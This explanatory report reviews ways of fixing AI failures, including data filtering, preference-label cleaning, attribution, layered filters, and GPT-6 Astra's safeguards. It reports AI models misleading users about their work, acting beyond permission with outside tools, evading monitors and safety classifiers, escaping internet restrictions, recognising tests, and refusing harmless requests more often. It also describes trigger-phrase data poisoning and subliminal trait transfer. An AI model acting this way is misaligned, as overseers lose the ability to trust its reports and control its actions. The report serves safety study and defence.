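The formula assumes that every round catches the same share of what is left, which holds only if the filter's failures are random rather than systematic. A filter that misses one harmful document in five by chance will catch most of those on another pass, but one that misses them because it doesn't recognise a certain kind of harm will miss the same fifth every time. A model trained on less of that kind of harm could even become worse at spotting it. Robin Young acknowledges this risk and suggests overtly harmful text might still stand out as unusual to a model trained on clean text.

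The paper also gives a limit on how much useful text the process can remove:

share of useful text lost ≤ (share of harmful text removed) × (dual-use documents ÷ useful documents)

If 2% of useful documents are dual-use, removing 90% of the harmful text would remove at most 1.8% of the useful text. The paper states this for any corpus, but it holds only if the filter removes dual-use documents at no higher rate than other harmful ones and never removes a purely harmless document, which real filters do.

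The proposal includes no experiments. Its practical advantage is that people can read samples of the final corpus, which they can't do with a model's weights. But if a model judges its own training corpus acceptable, that only shows that the two are consistent. If the original definition of harm was poor, both will reflect it. Reading one document at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining several.

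### When preference labels contradict each other

Fine-tuning data needs cleaning for a different reason. In preference training, people or models compare two answers, and they often disagree or make mistakes. Suppose annotators see a frank and a flattering answer to the same prompt, and a share *q* of them prefer the frank one. If *m* stands for the total inside σ in the preference-training loss given earlier, the average loss is

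−*q* log σ(*m*) − (1 − *q*) log σ(−*m*)

This is lowest when σ(*m*) = *q*. If the annotators split evenly, the best *m* is zero, so training leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged. A model that flattered on half its runs would continue to do so. If 90% of annotators preferred flattery, the labels would be highly consistent, but training on them would turn an occasional fault into a regular one.

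Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning such data in the PrefCleanBench benchmark. Some methods use a language model to judge which answer is better, some use reward models, and others apply rules of thumb, such as keeping a varied set of prompts. Most come in two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that flips their labels. The researchers cleaned four public datasets with each method, trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset, and used a separate reward model to score the trained models' answers. Higher scores are better, but scores are comparable only within a column.

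| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| One language model judges, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| One language model judges, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
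| All six reward models agree, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |

Only one of the 13 cleaning methods, removing pairs that a majority of six reward models disagreed with, raised the score on all four datasets. Ten of the 13 lowered the score on UltraFeedback, so cleaning can evidently be worse than leaving the data alone.

Flipping labels is probably riskier than removing pairs, because the checkers also make mistakes. If they flag 100 pairs and are right about 60, flipping corrects 60 labels and makes 40 correct ones wrong. Removing all 100 loses 40 good examples but adds no wrong labels. As in any majority vote, errors that the voters share are not corrected, so filtering with six reward models that all score flattery highly would keep the pairs labelled in favour of flattering answers and remove those labelled in favour of frank ones.

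Both of the benchmark's measures are averages over prompts, so they don't show how consistent a model is. The reward model that scores the answers may also share biases with the reward models used to select the data. This concern is somewhat less serious because GPT-4o, used as a second judge, rated the answers after majority removal at least as good as those after no cleaning in 65% to 77% of comparisons, depending on the dataset.

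### Finding the examples behind a fault

Instead of searching for text that looks harmful, a developer could start with a bad answer and look for the training examples that caused it. This is *data attribution*. One approach uses *influence functions*, which extend the comparison of gradients in the previous section:

influence of A on B ≈ **g**_A · (**H**⁻¹ **g**_B)

As before, **g**_A and **g**_B are the gradients for training example A and for answer B, the answer under investigation. The matrix **H** describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change, and inverting it corrects for how easily training can move the weights in each direction. A large positive result suggests that learning A made the model more likely to give answer B.

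Attribution could catch examples that a content filter would pass. Rathi and Radford note that some training text improves a capability without containing any of the relevant knowledge. They also cite an early case in which OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from short phrases in English documents. They chose to filter tokens partly because earlier work with influence functions found that influence can vary greatly between tokens in one document.

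The method is still more a future possibility than a routine repair. Chen, Tucker and colleagues list influence functions as future work for choosing what to filter. Calculating a gradient for every example in a corpus takes about as much computation as training on it once, so a developer has to narrow the candidates first. **H** is also far too large to calculate exactly for a big model. Even a good estimate needs to be checked by retraining without the suspect examples. That check is practical for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples, which is where attribution looks most useful today. If a bad habit came from millions of documents, each with a tiny influence, attribution would find few that stood out.

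### Clean-looking data and planted data

Some training data passes on a fault even though nothing in it looks wrong. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a number. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal on more than 60% of runs, up from 12%. Numbers written by a misaligned model passed on some of its misalignment in the same way.

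The effect depended on the two models sharing the same starting weights. It mostly disappeared when they came from different families, which suggests that the numbers carried a pattern only a closely related model would learn. Readers and classifiers that look for harmful meaning could not remove this pattern. Developers can instead record which model wrote each synthetic example, and avoid training a model on text from a closely related faulty model. This matters for data sanitisation because rewriting harmful documents fills a corpus with text written by models.

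An attacker can also plant documents in the training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which they added documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase. The number needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

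A filter that catches 99% of planted documents may not be enough, because an attacker who plants 25,000 would still have 250 left. In a corpus of 400 million documents, 25,000 is only one in 16,000. The experiment tested a harmless effect that is easy to spot, and it is uncertain whether as few as 250 documents could install subtler behaviour in much larger models.

The resulting fault is a systematic failure of the most hidden sort, because the model behaves normally on every prompt without the trigger.

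### What does retraining cost?

Filtering adds little computation if a developer is about to train a model anyway, but using it to repair a finished model takes a great deal, because the model has to be trained again. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% as many operations as training did. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

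A rough rule gives the cost of training. Each parameter needs about six operations per token, so a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens needs

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

If an H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, that takes about 16,000 processor-hours, or eight days on the same 80 processors. The table assumes a rental price of $3 an hour and excludes salaries, data and failed attempts.

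| Job | Processor-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning attack on a Deep Ignorance model | 34 | $100 |
| One model in the 4chan experiment | up to 192 | up to $580 |
| Filtering the Deep Ignorance corpus | 2,880 | $8,600 |
| Training one Deep Ignorance model | about 16,000 | $47,000 |

Filtering comes to 18% of the training time here, not 0.83%, probably because word searches and small classifiers leave much of a processor idle. But the developer only has to filter the data once and can then train any number of models on it. The attack takes little effort only for someone who already has the right data.

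A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens costs 100 times as much to train, or $4.7 million by the same estimate. For a company whose pretraining run costs $100 million, a filter that adds 1% costs $1 million. If the company found a fault afterwards, pretraining again would cost another $100 million, and it would also have to repeat all the fine-tuning and testing. Five rounds of curation and pretraining at that scale would cost $500 million. Few faults would justify pretraining again, so a developer will normally save the improved filter for the next model and use a faster fix in the meantime.

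There is little public research on filtering training data because of the cost and time involved, according to Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance* and is cited in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). She says large companies could do the work but keep the details of their pretraining secret. OpenAI has said that it filtered the training data of its 2025 open-weight model to remove hazardous biological knowledge.

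After cleaning preference labels, a developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than pretraining again. Fine-tuning a model the size of Llama 3 8B usually takes hours, so it is practical to try several cleaning methods and compare the results prompt by prompt.

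## Which remedy fits which failure, and how do they combine?

A developer with a list of failing prompts should start by running them again, because the right remedy depends partly on how often each one fails. A majority vote won't correct a mistake that the model makes on every run, and few developers would pretrain a new model to remove a mistake that appears on one run in fifty.

### Running the failing prompts again

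Suppose the developer runs each failing prompt 20 times at the settings users get, and does the same with four rewordings that should get the same answer. That makes 100 runs per prompt, or $1 at $0.01 a run. The failure that put a prompt on the list shouldn't count towards its failure rate. Model A fails on 1% of runs of every prompt, so 82% of the prompts on its list would pass all 20 reruns of the original wording.

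The earlier split of error into bias and variance can be extended to cover wording. If *p*ᵢ is the failure rate on wording *i*, then for pass-or-fail results

average of *p*ᵢ = (average of *p*ᵢ)² + variance of *p*ᵢ across wordings + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

The squared average is the systematic part of the error, the variance across wordings is the part that depends on wording, and the last term is the random part. The table gives each as a share of the total.

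| Failure rates on five wordings | Average | Systematic | Wording-dependent | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on all five | 20% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 100% on one, 0% on four | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 100% on three, 50% on two | 80% | 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% on all five | 90% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Two of these prompts fail 20% of the time on average but need different treatment. If the failures are random, a majority vote over five repeats cuts the failure rate to 5.8%. If they all come from one bad wording, the vote has to be taken over rewordings of the prompt instead.

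With only five runs per wording, random failures are easy to mistake for failures caused by the wording. A prompt that fails 20% of the time under every wording will often show no failures with one wording and two with the next.

When a model fails at random, a developer can take a majority vote over several answers or use a filter that draws a new answer each time it blocks one. When failures depend on the prompt's wording, the developer can vote over answers to reworded prompts or, if the model answers the plain wording well, use consistency training instead. If the model fails under every wording, the better answer has to come from a source other than the model's own answers. A filter can block the bad answers while the developer prepares a fine-tune. Cleaning the pretraining data makes sense mainly when the problem is that the model has dangerous knowledge.

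Repeated attempts can also help to show whether jailbreaks work at random or consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an attacker gets *n* attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that failed at random on 2% of attempts would pass a 50-attempt test only 36% of the time. If instead 2% of the attacker's goals always succeeded and the rest never did, the pass rate would stay at 98% however large *n* became. Real attackers change tactics between attempts, though, so a falling pass rate may also mean that they have found a wording that always works.

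### The four remedies compared

The costs in this table come from the examples in earlier sections. The times are rough estimates for a developer who already has good tests.

| | External filter | Majority vote | Fine-tuning on the failures | Data sanitisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures treated | Random or systematic, if the harm shows in the text | Random; wording-dependent if it votes over rewordings | Systematic or wording-dependent, once found | Systematic, where the model knows dangerous facts |
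| Access needed | API; weights for a probe | API | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Training corpus |
| One-off cost | Little for a ready-made filter | Almost none | Under an hour on one processor for a small model, plus people's time | A new pretraining run, from about $56,000 for a small model to $100 million or more |
| Cost per query | About 1% to 24% more compute | Three to five times the compute, for three to five samples | None | None |
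| Time to take effect | Hours to weeks | Hours | Days to weeks | Months, usually with the next model |
| Failures left over | Harm that looks harmless; false positives | Wrong answers that the model gives most often | Failures nobody collected; side effects | Bad conduct; facts supplied in the prompt |

A firm that uses someone else's model through an API can usually use filters and majority votes. It can't clean the pretraining data or attach a probe, and it can fine-tune only if the provider sells that service.

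Such a firm also depends on the provider's own safeguards, which may vary with the interface. OpenAI runs a monitor that can pause Astra when the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. The monitor doesn't run on requests through the older Chat Completions interface, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. When a request through the newer Responses interface arrives without a link to earlier ones, the monitor checks it and can send an alert, but can't automatically pause the conversation.

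### Why the failure rates don't simply multiply

If a model fails on 1% of its answers and the filter behind it misses 5% of those failures, users see a bad answer 0.05% of the time. If the filter misses half of the failures that this particular model makes, they see one 0.5% of the time, which is ten times as often. In general,

bad answers that get through = (model's failure rate) × (share of this model's failures that the filter misses)

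A filter's published miss rate usually comes from other prompts and other models' answers, so it may be a poor guide to the share of this model's failures that the filter will miss. That share can also change when the developer improves the model. Suppose a model fails on 10,000 of a million answers. Of these failures, 9,600 are obvious, and the filter misses 1% of them. The other 400 are disguised, and the filter misses them all. Fine-tuning then removes 95% of the obvious failures and none of the disguised ones.

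| Per million answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious failures | 9,600 | 480 |
| Disguised failures | 400 | 400 |
| Failures that the filter blocks | 9,504 | 475 |
| Failures that reach users | 496 | 405 |
| Filter's miss rate | 5% | 46% |

After fine-tuning, the model fails 91% less often, but only 18% fewer bad answers reach users. The fine-tune may still be worthwhile, because far fewer users have an answer blocked. A developer who multiplied the new failure rate by the filter's old miss rate would expect 44 bad answers per million to reach users instead of 405.

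The order of the steps matters too. Suppose a model gives the same bad answer on 60% of runs and a good one on 40%, and the system draws five samples. The filter never flags the good answer. It flags 95% of such bad answers every time they appear and never flags the other 5%.

| Order | Good answer | Bad answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, then filter the winner | 32% | 3.4% | 65% |
| Filter every sample, then vote | 89% | 3.4% | 7.4% |

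Filtering answers before the vote removes the most common answer when it is recognisably bad, so the vote can get a prompt right that it would otherwise get wrong. This requires five filter checks instead of one.

Extra filters involve a similar choice. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of bad answers and flag 1% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. A system that blocks an answer when either filter flags it misses 1% of bad answers and blocks about 2% of good ones. If it blocks an answer only when both filters flag it, it misses 19% of bad answers but blocks 0.01% of good ones.

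In human testing of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, the input classifier missed about one in seven of the attacks that got past the model's refusal training, and the output classifier missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past both the refusal training and the input classifier. Multiplying these rates is valid because each applies only to attacks that got past the earlier layers.

A developer can get the same figures by running the filter with blocking turned off, then measuring its miss rate on the model's bad answers alone. This takes a lot of data. At a failure rate of 1%, 10,000 answers contain about 100 failures, and if the filter misses five of them, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

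### The safeguards around GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection and disruption of abuse as protections against misuse. It doesn't list majority voting, perhaps because Astra often writes long text or acts through tools, and voting is hard to apply to either.

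Training made Astra itself much harder to misuse. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On biology prompts, Astra gave safer answers but refused harmless requests about twice as often.

| Biology prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk, answered safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use, answered safely | 91.1% | 97.0% |
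| Harmless, not refused needlessly | 98.9% | 97.8% |

The filters form a cascade. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which blocks high-risk answers. In higher-risk uses, classifiers also check Astra's activations. If the activations suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text until a separate check blocks or clears the answer. Accounts that keep triggering the monitors may get stricter refusals or a ban.

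OpenAI worries less about one biology answer getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. This argument holds for random failures: if each request had a 0.05% chance of getting through, an attacker would need 2,000 tries on average for each useful answer and would probably lose the account first. But a universal jailbreak is a systematic failure, so it might work on the first try and again at every later step.

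OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two layers don't fail together. This should reduce shared mistakes, but if the company's policy omits a danger, both layers may let it through.

An outside test of the guarded system gave weaker results than OpenAI's own tests of the model's refusals. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also answered fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about which requests a model should refuse, and SecureBio has noted that some non-refusals are riskier than others. Even so, the result is a reason to test the whole system on outsiders' prompts instead of inferring its safety from each layer's score.

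The monitor for unauthorised behaviour reads Astra's written reasoning as well as its actions, so it depends partly on the model it guards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and when told to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. Models also occasionally work against filters without such instructions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring caught occasional attempts by the model to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions. If such an attempt succeeds, the model's failure causes the filter's miss, so the two are not independent.

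Perfect scores also need careful interpretation. In a simulated hacking test with forbidden shortcuts, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcuts in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. A few days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note to its system card that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on LessWrong, argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

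### How one remedy supplies another

A filter's log contains prompts on which the model may fail, and OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals partly on examples from real use. But an unreviewed log makes poor training data. In the earlier example of a service with few harmful users, only 16% of flags were correct, so a model trained to refuse everything in the log would mostly learn to refuse harmless requests. Once reviewers have sorted the log, the false flags can be used to teach the model which suspicious-looking requests it should answer.

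The log also contains only answers that the filter flagged. Training on it mostly removes failures that the filter would have blocked anyway, like the obvious ones in the fine-tuning example. To find the others, reviewers have to read answers that the filter passed. With 496 missed failures per million answers, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 39% chance of including one, so reviewers should start with answers that are more likely to be failures, such as those that users complained about or that a probe and a separate classifier score very differently.

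Disagreement among samples can also identify prompts for review. If five samples split three to two, the system can send the prompt to a person, and the approved answer can become a fine-tuning example. A prompt that fails 20% of the time has a 67% chance of producing some disagreement among five samples. A prompt that fails every time produces none, so this method has to run alongside tests with known answers.

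Test prompts have to stay out of this training data. Half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacking model that the company didn't use to generate training data. Developers should also keep at least one monitor out of training as a check, because a model rewarded for passing a monitor may learn to write whatever that monitor passes.

### Restricting or withholding a model

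If the remaining risk is too high, a developer can limit who can use the model's most dangerous abilities. Under its default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real. It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

A developer can also withhold a new model and keep the old one in service. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. The company confirmed on 28 September that it had dropped the release, without giving a new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays Reuters. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

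Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* describes the cancelled model, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was less inclined to avoid work, but internal tests found that it had become worse in two ways. It sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it sometimes carried on without asking permission, even using outside tools when that could be risky. Jain described a trade-off between respecting limits and persisting when a task gets hard. A model that gives up less easily has more chances to go beyond what the user allowed, so the improvement and the faults may be connected.

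Neither fault is easy to catch from the text alone. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised behaviour has access to the agent's actions, but it runs alongside the agent, so harm can happen before it intervenes. OpenAI had written a few weeks earlier that such monitors can't replace good alignment.

Withholding GPT-6.1 spared users its faults, whereas the public had used the GPT-4o update for days before OpenAI rolled it back. But withholding a model doesn't protect against what it does inside the company. In September, OpenAI also halted training of its most powerful models after an agent found a loophole in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company treats that incident as separate from the GPT-6.1 decision.

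OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. The company had only recently resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That fault resembles the misleading reports that helped to stop GPT-6.1. The model had also become less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted its refusals for high-risk requests. It showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so good results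 from those tests and monitors are weaker evidence than they were for the older model.
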